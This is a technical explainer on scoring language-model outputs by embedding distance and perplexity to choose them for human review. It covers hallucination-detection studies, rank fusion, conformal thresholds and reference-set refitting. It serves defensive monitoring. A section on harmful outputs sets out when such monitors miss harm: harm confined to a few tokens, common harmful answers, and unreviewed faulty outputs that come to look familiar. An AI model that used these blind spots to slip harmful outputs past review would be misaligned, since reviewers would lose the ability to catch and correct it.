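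Both figures can be true because τ is the share of pairs that two rankings order the same way, minus the share they order differently. Suppose sources A and B each supply 100 summaries, and every summary from A is both better and more familiar than every summary from B. Within each source, familiarity and quality are unrelated. Of the 19,900 pairs, 10,000 contain one summary from each source, and the two rankings order all of these the same way. They order about half of the remaining pairs the same way and half differently, so those pairs cancel out. τ is then about 0.50, although the score only distinguishes the two sources.

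A team whose outputs all come from one task should therefore expect something like the BBC figure. The higher figure applies to a system that receives documents of every kind and handles some kinds badly.

Perplexity, by contrast, agreed less with human ratings as the summaries became more novel. The decline was steady, and agreement was 0.256 on BBC summaries but only 0.068 on chats. Ren and colleagues attribute this to the two scores measuring different kinds of uncertainty. Perplexity reflects ambiguity in the text itself, such as several equally good ways to continue a sentence, while distance reflects a lack of similar training data.

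### Combining distance with perplexity

If the two scores make different mistakes, a combination may beat either one. The scores cannot simply be added, because perplexity might range from 1 to 10 in a batch where the distances range over hundreds, and the sum would then follow the distance alone. Rank fusion avoids this problem by adding positions instead of values:

1. Sort the batch by perplexity and give each output its percentile, from near 0 for the lowest to 100 for the highest.
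2. Do the same for the distance score.
3. Add the two percentiles.

If the percentiles for perplexity and distance are added together, an output at the 95th percentile for perplexity and the 20th for distance scores 115. An output at the 80th percentile for perplexity and the 85th for distance scores 165, so it ranks as more suspicious even though its perplexity is lower.

Ren and colleagues also trained a linear regression on a random tenth of the data to predict quality from perplexity and the relative Mahalanobis scores of the input and the output. They trained it on an automatic quality measure, not on the human ratings. The table shows how well each score agrees with quality, with signs set so that a higher τ is better. For translation, the quality measure is BLEURT.

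| Score | BBC summaries | All four summary sources | Familiar translations | All translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 | 0.309 | 0.286 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, input | 0.015 | 0.336 | 0.147 | 0.195 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, output | 0.053 | 0.385 | 0.086 | 0.170 |
| Rank fusion, perplexity and output distance | 0.250 | 0.415 | 0.323 | 0.356 |
| Linear regression | 0.235 | 0.422 | 0.318 | 0.352 |

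When the sources were mixed, rank fusion of the distance and perplexity beat either one alone. Adding the distance to perplexity changed almost nothing within the BBC material and helped only a little within the familiar translations. The regression did about as well as rank fusion but, unlike rank fusion, needs quality labels.

Rank fusion discards the size of differences. If one output lies ten times as far from the reference set as any other, its percentile is still only slightly higher than that of the next-farthest output. The percentiles also depend on the batch, so even if every output in a week's batch is poor, half of them still rank below the median.

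### Selective generation

Selective generation means withholding outputs from users when a score indicates that they are likely to be bad. Ren and colleagues tested it by removing the highest-scoring share of outputs and computing the average quality of the rest, for every share from none to nearly all. With a good score, this removes bad outputs first, so the average rises quickly.

On summaries, the distance score beat perplexity at almost every share removed, and the combined scores did better still. The combined scores removed the Reddit stories and chats first, and removed no BBC or CNN summaries until about 30% of all summaries were gone. The Reddit stories and chats, the two distant sources, made up half of this test set, a much larger share than most teams would see.

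For translations, perplexity was the better filtering score until the filter had withheld more than 65% of the outputs, and distance was better after that. With the combined score, the filter withheld the legal sentences, which the translator handled best, almost last.

According to *Rainproof*, an OOD filter can discard good outputs and keep bad ones. Suppose that 800 familiar outputs are 90% acceptable and 200 unfamiliar ones are 95% acceptable. A perfect OOD detector would withhold the 200 unfamiliar outputs, which would lower the acceptable share of those shown from 91% to 90%.

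Later studies condense the whole curve into one number, the prediction–rejection ratio (PRR). It compares the average height of the score's curve with that of random removal and of an oracle that always removes the worst output first:

PRR = (score − random) / (oracle − random).

For example, there might be four answers, two good and two bad, and a score that removes a bad one, then a good one, then the other bad one. The share of good answers among those left starts at 0.5 and becomes 0.67, 0.5 and 1, which averages 0.67. The average is 0.5 for random removal and 0.79 for an oracle that removes the bad answers first. The score achieves 57% of the oracle's improvement over random removal, so its PRR is 0.57. A PRR of 0 means the score is no better than chance, and a negative PRR means it tends to remove good answers first.

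### Forty-six estimators on unsupported statements

The broadest test of distances as error detectors is *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*. It compared 46 scores on three open models from 2023: Mistral-7B-Instruct and two sizes of Llama 2. A hallucination here means a claim that lacks support in the documents supplied or in what the model should have learned in training. The four tasks define it differently:

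- RAGTruth gives the model documents to summarize or answer from. Human annotators marked every passage that the documents did not support, and one such passage makes the response wrong.
- PreciseWikiQA asks short factual questions drawn from Wikipedia, without supplying the page.
- LongWiki asks for long answers. A larger language model splits each answer into claims and checks them against Wikipedia, and an answer counts as wrong if too few of its claims have support.
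- NonExistentRefusal asks about things that do not exist. The answer is wrong if the model accepts the false premise.

For each task and model, the researchers averaged the hidden states of each answer's tokens and fitted the Gaussian to 1,000 training examples. They then scored about 2,000 other answers. They used C4 as the background data for the relative score. They also tested a robust variant that reduces the dimension and then applies the minimum covariance determinant.

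The scores were ranked for each of the 12 combinations of task and model. The Mahalanobis and relative Mahalanobis scores were each among the bottom five in ten of these rankings, and the robust variant was in seven. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models. "Sequence probability" is the model's probability for its whole answer, with less probable answers scoring higher, and "length" is the number of tokens.

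| Task | Share of answers wrong, by model | Mahalanobis | Relative | Robust | Sequence probability | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 57–67% | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| PreciseWikiQA | 86–93% | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| LongWiki | 74–89% | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| NonExistentRefusal | 83–96% | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

No score was reliable everywhere. One of the steadiest, which checks whether the alternatives the model considered for each word would have changed the meaning, had AUROCs between 0.61 and 0.73. But the distances were often worse than chance. On RAGTruth, the Mahalanobis score had an average PRR of −0.48, so withholding the most distant answers would have left a worse set than withholding answers at random.

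The researchers suggest that false statements need not look atypical, because the same model produces both true and false ones. For example, a wrong year in a short answer looks much like the right year. This is a good reason to expect an AUROC near 0.5, as on PreciseWikiQA. It does not explain the AUROC of 0.27 on RAGTruth, where wrong answers were usually closer to the reference set than correct ones. Reversing the score would have given 0.73, above the 0.69 of the best of the 46 scores on that task.

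#### Length again

Answer length is one likely cause of the Mahalanobis score's poor results. Short answers tend to score as more novel, but on RAGTruth the longer answers were more often wrong. For the larger Llama 2 model, the share of wrong answers rose from 27% in the shortest fifth to 85% in the longest. A score that ranks short answers as more novel would therefore tend to rank correct answers as more novel than wrong ones. The Mahalanobis score did worst on RAGTruth and NonExistentRefusal, the two tasks where length predicted errors best.

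The match is imperfect, because longer answers were also somewhat more often wrong on PreciseWikiQA, where the Mahalanobis score was at chance instead of below it. Length might also explain part of the success of sequence probability, which falls with every token the model adds. Perplexity, which averages over the tokens, had an AUROC of only 0.44 on RAGTruth.

#### A covariance matrix from 1,000 answers

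The fit itself may have contributed, because 1,000 answers leave at least 3,097 of the 4,096 directions in the 7-billion-parameter models with an estimated variance of zero. The researchers used unmodified estimators from LM-Polygraph, an open software library. The current version of *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.mahalanobis_distance* lists 15 constants between 10⁻¹⁵ and 0.1 that the program can add to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. This makes the matrix invertible, but it gives each direction with zero estimated variance a weight of one divided by the constant.

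Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and the constant is 0.1, the largest in the list. Every reference answer lies within the 999 directions that the reference set spans, and none can score above 999. A new answer from the same source also varies in the 3,097 empty directions, which add about 3,097/0.1, or 31,000, to its score. Every new answer would score at least 30 times as high as every reference answer, whatever its content, and smaller constants would widen the gap. Shrinkage would give the empty directions a more moderate weight.

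The results contain a hint that this happened. The study also tested a hybrid of perplexity and the Mahalanobis score, using rank fusion with percentiles relative to the 1,000 training examples instead of the current batch. If every new answer is farther away than all the training answers, they all get the 100th percentile for distance, and the hybrid ranks them exactly as perplexity does. The hybrid and perplexity had the same average AUROCs to two decimals on the four tasks (0.44, 0.64, 0.57 and 0.43). Saturated percentiles would produce this match, but there may be other explanations. Ren and colleagues used percentiles within the batch, which cannot saturate in this way.

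The relative score in this study also differs from the one that Ren and colleagues defined. It subtracts the distances themselves instead of their squares, so it is no longer a log likelihood ratio and can rank texts differently. Suppose one answer has squared distances of 100 to the reference set and 64 to the background, and a second has 400 and 361. The original definition gives scores of 36 and 39, which ranks the second answer as more novel. The study's version gives 10 − 8 = 2 and 20 − 19 = 1, which ranks the first as more novel.

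### Distances for single tokens

Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models*, also found that the ordinary Mahalanobis, relative and robust scores had a PRR close to or below zero on most tasks. They then changed what the Gaussian describes. Their method requires a set of prompts with the model's answers and a judgment of how good each answer is:

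1. Discard the bad answers. On five of the datasets, an answer had to match the correct one exactly. On the others, it needed a score above 0.3 from AlignScore, a separate model that estimates whether one text supports another.
2. At each layer of the language model, fit a mean and a covariance matrix to the hidden states of all tokens in the remaining answers.
3. For a new answer, compute the Mahalanobis score of every token at every layer and average over the tokens, which gives one number per layer.
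4. Compress these numbers to ten and train a linear regression to predict the answer's quality from them, using a part of the training data that did not go into the Gaussians.
5. Refit the Gaussians on the whole training set.

The relative version also subtracts each token's distance to a background distribution fitted on a broad corpus. Another variant adds the probability of the whole answer as an input to the regression.

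Averaging the distances is different from taking the distance of the average. If hᵢ are the hidden states of an answer's tokens and z is their average, then

the average of (hᵢ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (hᵢ − μ) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) + the average of (hᵢ − z)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (hᵢ − z).

The first term on the right is the distance of the embedding, and the second measures how widely the tokens scatter around it. For example, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, two tokens at 3 and −3 average to an embedding of 0, which scores 0, but their token-level score is 9.

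With this change, a strange passage that makes up a tenth of an answer contributes a tenth of its own score to the answer's score, instead of a hundredth. The expected score of an ordinary answer no longer depends on its length, because each token contributes the same amount on average. The covariance matrix is also easier to estimate, because 1,000 answers of 200 tokens supply 200,000 hidden states, though tokens from the same answer are not independent.

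Even without the regression, the token-level distance beat the ordinary one on every dataset except a set of chat summaries, where the two were similar. It usually worked best at the middle layers. Discarding the bad answers in step 1 helped a lot, raising the PRR by 0.2 to 0.3 on a set of medical questions and on TruthfulQA, which collects questions that people often answer wrongly.

The next table gives the PRR of the regression on Llama 3.1 8B, an open model. Quality is measured by accuracy for the last two tasks and by AlignScore for the others.

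| Task | Sequence probability | Relative token distances | Distances and probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSum, BBC summaries | −0.128 | 0.181 | 0.179 |
| SamSum, chat summaries | 0.218 | 0.282 | 0.408 |
| CNN and Daily Mail summaries | 0.096 | −0.004 | 0.016 |
| PubMedQA, biomedical research | −0.011 | 0.213 | 0.202 |
| MedQUAD, medical questions | 0.356 | 0.559 | 0.575 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.277 | 0.251 | 0.353 |
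| CoQA, questions about a passage | 0.450 | 0.324 | 0.419 |
| SciQ, science questions | 0.582 | 0.542 | 0.542 |
| TriviaQA | 0.687 | 0.394 | 0.702 |
| GSM8k, school mathematics | 0.380 | 0.606 | 0.642 |
| MMLU, multiple choice | 0.405 | 0.504 | 0.816 |

The distances alone beat sequence probability on six of the 11 tasks, and the combination beat it on eight. Not all of these gains carried over to Google's Gemma 2 9B. On MMLU, the combination had a PRR of 0.769 with that model, and sequence probability alone had 0.784. The method added only 5% to 8% to the time needed to generate an answer, while methods that generate several answers to each prompt added at least 315%.

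#### How much of this is distance?

The regression learns from examples which pattern of distances goes with bad answers, so its output no longer measures novelty. It can give a layer a negative weight if wrong answers lie closer to the reference set there, which a fixed distance score cannot do. A high PRR for the regression therefore shows that the distances contain information about quality, but not that a large distance means a bad answer.

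The supervised method also does worse on tasks it wasn't trained on. Vazhentsev and colleagues trained it on 400 examples from each of the other datasets and tested it on the one left out. On TruthfulQA, the PRR for distances combined with probability fell from 0.353 to 0.122, below the 0.277 of sequence probability, which needs no training. On MedQUAD, it fell from 0.575 to 0.304, again below sequence probability. Another way of combining the two, which tunes the weight of each score, did better, with 0.355 on MedQUAD and 0.283 on TruthfulQA, about the same as sequence probability alone. So the labels need to come from the team's own task, though 200 to 500 examples did nearly as well as thousands on most datasets.

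### What the reference set contained

The studies disagree partly because they used different reference data. Ren and colleagues used human-written summaries. The 2026 study of 46 scores fitted its Gaussians to each task's training split without removing wrong answers, while Vazhentsev and colleagues kept only good answers.

A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose that correct and wrong answers differ along one direction by a gap of δ, that both kinds have variance 1 there, and that a share q of the reference set is wrong. The fitted mean lies qδ from the correct answers and (1 − q)δ from the wrong ones, and the fitted variance is 1 + q(1 − q)δ². The center of the wrong answers then scores higher than the center of the correct ones by

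δ² (1 − 2q) / [1 + q(1 − q)δ²].

With δ = 10, wrong answers score 100 higher than correct ones if the reference set contains no wrong answers, and 8 higher if 10% of the set is wrong answers. At 50%, the difference is zero. At 90%, wrong answers score 8 lower, because they make up most of the reference set.

In each of the 12 combinations of task and model in the 2026 study, more than half of the evaluated answers were wrong. The training answers came from the same tasks, so they were probably wrong about as often. NonExistentRefusal is the task where correct answers were most plausibly the unusual ones. The models refused to describe something that doesn't exist only 4% to 17% of the time, and a refusal reads quite differently from an invented description.

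The model predicts only a small reversal for RAGTruth, where about 60% of answers were wrong, yet the AUROC was lowest there. Length explains that result better. On PreciseWikiQA, nearly 90% of answers were wrong and the AUROC was still 0.50, which suggests that δ was close to zero. If wrong answers do not differ from correct ones in the embedding, cleaning the reference set cannot help.

Current models make fewer mistakes on such questions than models from 2023, so an unfiltered reference set would now contain fewer wrong answers. But q = 0.1 already removes most of the difference in the calculation above. Vazhentsev and colleagues saw a related trade-off on MedQUAD. A quality threshold of 0.1 let in incorrect answers and a threshold of 0.8 excluded correct ones. Both gave a lower PRR than a threshold of 0.3.

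### When harmful outputs look ordinary

The results above concern errors, but the same reasoning applies to harm. A harmful output gets a large distance if the reference set contains few outputs like it and the harm changes the embedding.

A harmful output has a large distance when it falls outside the model's normal job. If a support assistant that answers questions about deliveries starts writing malicious code, the code will lie far from every approved answer. A harmless poem will too, because the distance depends on the change of task rather than the danger.

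The second condition fails when the harm lies in a few tokens of an otherwise normal answer, such as a wrong dose in a routine clinic summary. Measuring distance for each token reduces the effect of averaging, but it helps only if the hidden states of those few tokens are unusual.

The first condition fails when the harmful behavior is common. NonExistentRefusal is the closest example in the studies above. A model that describes a nonexistent medicine could hurt someone who relies on the description. On this task, Mistral-7B-Instruct accepted the false premise in 94% of its answers, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.26. A team that built its reference set from this model's recent answers and reviewed the most distant ones would mostly have read the refusals, which were the safe answers.

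Refusals could cause the same problem in other systems. If an assistant rarely refuses, its refusal of a dangerous request is unusual, while step-by-step instructions for something dangerous may resemble the many harmless instructions in the reference set. A model update poses a similar risk. If the new version introduces a flaw into a large share of its answers and the team adds those answers to the reference set without reading them, answers with that flaw soon look familiar.

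Even a score that separates harmful outputs well will mostly flag harmless ones, because harmful outputs are rare. Suppose that one output in 10,000 is harmful, and that a threshold catches 90% of the harmful outputs and flags 5% of the others. Among a million outputs, it flags 90 harmful ones and about 50,000 harmless ones. A flagged output is about 18 times as likely to be harmful as a random one, but a reviewer still reads about 560 flagged outputs for each harmful one. If harmful outputs have the same distribution of distances as harmless ones, the threshold catches only about 5 of the 100 harmful outputs. The reviewer then reads about 10,000 outputs for each harmful one, the same as with random selection.

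## How should a distance score be set up to choose outputs for review?

To select outputs for review by distance, a team has to choose a reference set, the text to embed, a layer, a scaling, and either a covariance estimate or a number of neighbors. Relative Mahalanobis distance also needs a background corpus. The team then has to use the scores to select no more outputs than its reviewers can read.

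### The reference set

A reference set of approved outputs is better than one of all past outputs, which is easier to collect but gives low distances to outputs that repeat past mistakes. Vazhentsev and colleagues and *LPDS* (2026) both fit the Gaussian only to good answers. *LPDS* measures how far a model's response to a problem is from its correct responses to variations of that problem.

A team without enough approved outputs can clean a larger set. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025) uses a limited labeling budget to check the reference items a detector rates as most suspicious, and removes only the confirmed outliers. This finds unusual mistakes but misses those that look routine.

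Approved outputs can also be a skewed sample. If reviewers read only the most distant 5% of outputs, a reference set built from their approvals would contain few routine outputs, so the team should also add approved outputs from a random sample.

### Prompt or answer, and which layer

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2025) tests Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbor scores on prompts to decide which queries a document-based question-answering system should decline. For reviewing finished outputs, scoring the answer is usually more informative than scoring the prompt. Ren and colleagues found this for summaries but not for translations.

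*Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026) compared the average hidden state of the answer with the hidden state of the prompt's last token for detecting errors in answers to numerical questions about company filings. The detector was a probe, a logistic regression trained on graded answers to predict errors from hidden states. With Qwen3-8B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.786 using the answer average and 0.723 using the last prompt token. The answer average did better for all three models on both datasets. Because the probe learned from labeled errors, these results show where information about errors lies, but not that a distance can extract it.

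The final layer is a common default, but earlier layers often work better. In *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026) embedded program functions with security flaws and their patched versions using CodeBERT, a 12-layer transformer. They measured how well nearest-neighbor distance detected functions from new projects, later years or unfamiliar kinds of fix. The average AUROC was 0.739 at layer 3 and 0.708 at layer 12. It was 0.500 before the first layer because they used the hidden state of a marker token, which is the same for every text until the model adds context.

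Wang's probe worked best about two-thirds of the way through Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B and halfway through Llama-3.1-8B. Using the layer two-thirds of the way through Llama instead lowered AUROC by only 0.013. A middle layer is therefore a reasonable start, and a team that has already reviewed some good and bad outputs can use them to compare a few layers.

### Scaling, covariance and background

Dividing embeddings by their length often helps, but a few dominant entries can distort the result. Whitening removes their influence by subtracting the reference mean, rotating the embedding onto the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix and dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. The squared length of a whitened embedding is its Mahalanobis score, so a nearest-neighbor search on whitened embeddings combines local comparison with the Mahalanobis weighting of directions. In Ievtushenko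 and colleagues' tests, whitening raised the best nearest-neighbor AUROC from 0.710 to 0.739.

Whitening, like the Mahalanobis score, needs a good covariance estimate. In the CodeBERT study, this estimate came from up to 14,440 functions, or about 19 for each of the model's 768 embedding dimensions. A team with fewer texts than dimensions should use a shrinkage estimate of the covariance.

Keeping only the diagonal of the covariance matrix requires just one variance per embedding entry, but it ignores correlations. If two entries each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.99, an embedding one unit above the mean in the first entry and one unit below it in the second scores 2 with the diagonal and 200 with the full matrix. The diagonal Mahalanobis score reached at most 0.547 on the program functions. The researchers attribute this low score to many clusters in the data, but they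 did not test a full covariance matrix, so using only the diagonal may be the cause.

To check the covariance estimate, the team can score familiar outputs that it left out of the fit and compare their average score with the reference set's. If the left-out outputs score several times higher, the covariance matrix fits the reference sample too closely.

For the relative score, the background set should match the reference set in text length and language and include the same legitimate formats. This match probably matters more than the choice of corpus, since Ren and colleagues got similar results on most sources with two different background corpora.

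### The number of neighbors and the cost of storage

On the program functions, k = 1 worked best. The best average AUROC fell from 0.739 at k = 1 to 0.676 at k = 10 and 0.598 at k = 100. For functions from new projects, k = 3 was slightly better. A somewhat larger k is safer if the reference set may contain faulty outputs, as long as k stays below the size of the smallest group that should count as familiar.

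The nearest-neighbor method also has to store the whole reference set. With 4,096 dimensions and 32-bit (four-byte) numbers, a covariance matrix takes 4,096 × 4,096 × 4 bytes, or about 67 MB, and each stored embedding takes about 16 KB.

| Reference texts | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbor, 32-bit | Nearest neighbor, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 67 MB | 134 MB | 164 MB | 82 MB |
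| 1,000,000 | 67 MB | 134 MB | 16.4 GB | 8.2 GB |

Storage is not a problem for a team with a few thousand approved outputs. With a million, the nearest-neighbor score takes about 4 billion multiplications to compare one new output with all of them, while the Mahalanobis score takes 17 million. *Zero-Shot Test-Time Canonicalization using Out-of-Distribution Scoring* (2026) mentions 16-bit storage and approximate search, with programs such as FAISS, as ways to reduce storage and computation.

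One form of approximate search sorts the stored embeddings into, say, 1,000 clusters and compares a new output only with members of the ten nearest clusters, or about 1% of the embeddings. This search sometimes misses a true neighbor, which makes the output look more novel than it is. The team should set its threshold using the same search method it uses in operation.

### Why AUROC does not settle a review budget

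Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 outputs are bad. A detector that catches 95% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 20% of the good ones sends reviewers 950 bad outputs and 19,800 good ones. Only 4.6% of the 20,750 outputs they review are bad.

If reviewers can read only 2,000 outputs, only the top of the ranking matters. Precision at a budget is the share of outputs worth catching among the highest-scoring outputs that fit the budget. The detector above has an AUROC of about 0.88, but if it ranks its 20,750 flagged outputs in no useful order, reviewers who read 2,000 of them will find about 92 bad ones, a precision of 4.6%. A second detector might place half of the bad outputs in its top 2,000 and rank everything else at random. Its AUROC is lower, about 0.74, but reviewers find 500 bad outputs, a precision of 25%.

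The precision that justifies review depends on costs. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) sets the threshold for sending content-moderation decisions to people by minimizing the combined cost of reviews and undetected errors. If a review costs $3 and a missed error costs $50, a review saves money on average when the chance of an error is above 6%, assuming the reviewer notices it. The queue with 4.6% precision would lose money on average, while the one with 25% precision would be well worth reviewing.

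*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review priority should depend on an error's impact, whether a reviewer can act on it and what the review costs, as well as on how likely the output is to be wrong. In its tests, this ranking nearly tied with one based on risk alone on one measure at a 20% budget. It did better on a second measure, but that result depends on assumptions about which types of error a reviewer can act on.

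### What distance and probes catch in simulated review

Ievtushenko and colleagues tested whether distance could identify mistakes in addition to unfamiliar code. They sorted 1,690 functions into ten equal groups by distance and measured how often a fine-tuned CodeBERT correctly labeled them as vulnerable or patched. Accuracy was 83.4% in the nearest group and 47.9% in the farthest, but distance ranked mistakes only weakly overall, with an AUROC of 0.593. Accuracy was 53.4% on the most distant 40% of functions, compared with 61.4% on all functions, so reviewing that 40% would catch about 48% of the mistakes, compared with 40% for a random sample of the same size.

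The signal was weaker for a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which was trained on the same task. Using CodeBERT's distances to rank its mistakes gave an AUROC of 0.556. Distance also put the wrong group first for review. Functions with flaws disclosed in 2024 lay farthest from the training data, but CodeBERT was right on 57.4% of them, compared with 51.7% of functions from new projects.

Wang's probe did better at a comparable task. By flagging 20% of Qwen3-8B's answers, it caught 45% of the errors. Asking the model whether its own answer was true caught 37%, and random selection would catch 20%. About 30% of the answers were wrong, so the probe's precision was about 68%. If only 1% were wrong, catching 45% of the errors by flagging 20% of the answers would give a precision of about 2%. The probe also needs labeled errors from the task at hand. Training it on one of two sets of financial questions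 and testing it on the other lowered the AUROC by 0.07 to 0.16.

Both studies used known correct answers in place of a reviewer, so neither measured how many errors a person would notice. The same is true of *CHILD* (2026), which simulates a clinic where physicians can check at most a fixed percentage of cases. Cases arrive one at a time, so the system must decide whether to request a check before seeing later ones. A team that reviews in daily batches can instead sort each batch by score and read from the top.

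### Calibrating the threshold

A team that must decide output by output needs a threshold, and the theoretical Gaussian one is unreliable. *Rainproof* sets its threshold so that at least 80% of familiar texts pass. That is too loose for most review queues, since it could flag up to 20,000 of every 100,000 familiar outputs. The team can choose a stricter level with familiar outputs that it did not use for the reference set:

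1. Score the n held-out outputs.
2. Score the new output and count how many held-out scores are at least as high.
3. Add 1 to the count and divide by n + 1. The result is called a conformal p-value.
4. Flag the output if the p-value is at most 0.05.

If 24 of 999 held-out outputs score at least as high as a new output, its p-value is 25/1,000, or 0.025, and the team flags it because that is below 0.05. A new output from the same source as the held-out ones has at most a 5% chance of being flagged, whatever the distribution of the scores. The 5% limit applies to the average over possible held-out samples. The actual rate typically varies by about two percentage points with 100 held-out outputs, and by less than one with 1,000.

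The guarantee applies only if the held-out and new outputs come from the same mixture, so Vellore and Jha filtered their reference set but never their held-out set. If the threshold is meant to flag 5% of good outputs, high-scoring bad outputs in the held-out set make it too high. Suppose 30 of 1,000 held-out outputs are bad and have the highest scores. The top 50 then include only 20 good outputs, so the threshold flags about 2% of good outputs instead of 5% and misses more bad outputs.

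Separate thresholds for different lengths prevent short answers from filling the queue. The team sorts the held-out outputs into length bands and computes each new output's p-value within its band. Each band needs at least 19 held-out outputs for a 5% threshold, and preferably hundreds. Separate thresholds make the false-alarm rate equal across lengths, but if long answers are more often wrong, the team may want to flag a larger share of them.

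Thresholds also go out of date. In 96 settings that included text, images and documents, Balachandran (2026), in *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection*, set thresholds on training data to flag 10% of familiar inputs. The same thresholds flagged 19.4% of later familiar inputs, which would nearly double a review queue.

### A random sample beside the flagged outputs

A team that reviews only flagged outputs can measure precision but not what it misses. In *ASAT*, Yamada, Vishwakarma and Vinayak (2025) have a person label every flagged input and a random share p of the unflagged ones. Each miss in the random sample counts 1/p times, because only a share p of the unflagged inputs is checked.

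In the example with 100,000 outputs, 79,250 go unflagged and 50 of those are bad. A 2% sample of the unflagged outputs contains 1,585, of which one is bad on average. Each sampled output represents 50, so one bad output in the sample gives an estimated share of bad outputs missed of 50/(950 + 50), or 5%, which is correct. But the sample has a 36% chance of containing no bad outputs, and the estimate would then be zero. A team whose errors are rare needs to pool samples over many weeks.

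The random sample matters because you cannot tell from familiar data alone how many bad outputs a threshold lets through. Yamada and colleagues cite an image benchmark in which thresholds that accepted 95% of familiar images (CIFAR-10) also accepted 32% to 91% of unfamiliar ones.

### Refitting after review

A team needs to add new outputs to the reference set as legitimate work changes, but adding them without review can hide errors. Suppose a new fault appears in 20 outputs a week, the embeddings of these outputs lie close together, and the threshold flags 12 of them. If the team adds every unflagged output to the reference set, eight faulty ones enter each week. After two weeks there are 16, so with k = 10 every later output with the fault has ten close neighbors and is not flagged.

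Balachandran measured this kind of feedback when unfamiliar inputs were rare and arrived in bursts. When a detector added the most familiar-looking inputs to its reference set, its AUROC fell by 0.026 on average. When a detector instead collected examples of unfamiliar inputs, more than 90% of its collection ended up being familiar data, and its AUROC fell by 0.163.

His remedy is to judge every candidate against a frozen set. Without labels, however, no method can distinguish a harmless change from a new fault that produces the same distances. He proves that if 5% of the inputs in the stream are faulty, a rule that keeps false alarms at 10% under harmless change may catch at most 69% of the faulty inputs in the worst case. A reviewer can determine whether the change is harmless by reading a sample of the new outputs.

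Frequent refitting may bring little benefit. Adding thousands of correctly identified familiar inputs changed his AUROCs by less than 0.005. Adding outputs is more likely to help when reviewers approve a kind that the reference set lacks. *Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (2026) does this for photographs of products. When an expert marks a flagged photograph as normal, the method adds only the patches that lie more than a fixed distance from the stored patches. A team could similarly add an approved output only if it has no close neighbor in the reference set, although this would overrepresent rare kinds in a fitted Gaussian.

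After each refit, the old threshold no longer applies, and testing the new score on labels used to fit it would make it look better than it is. Yamada and colleagues therefore base their guarantee on labels collected after the latest update. They keep the old score unless the new one accepts clearly more of the familiar inputs while still meeting the limit on misses.
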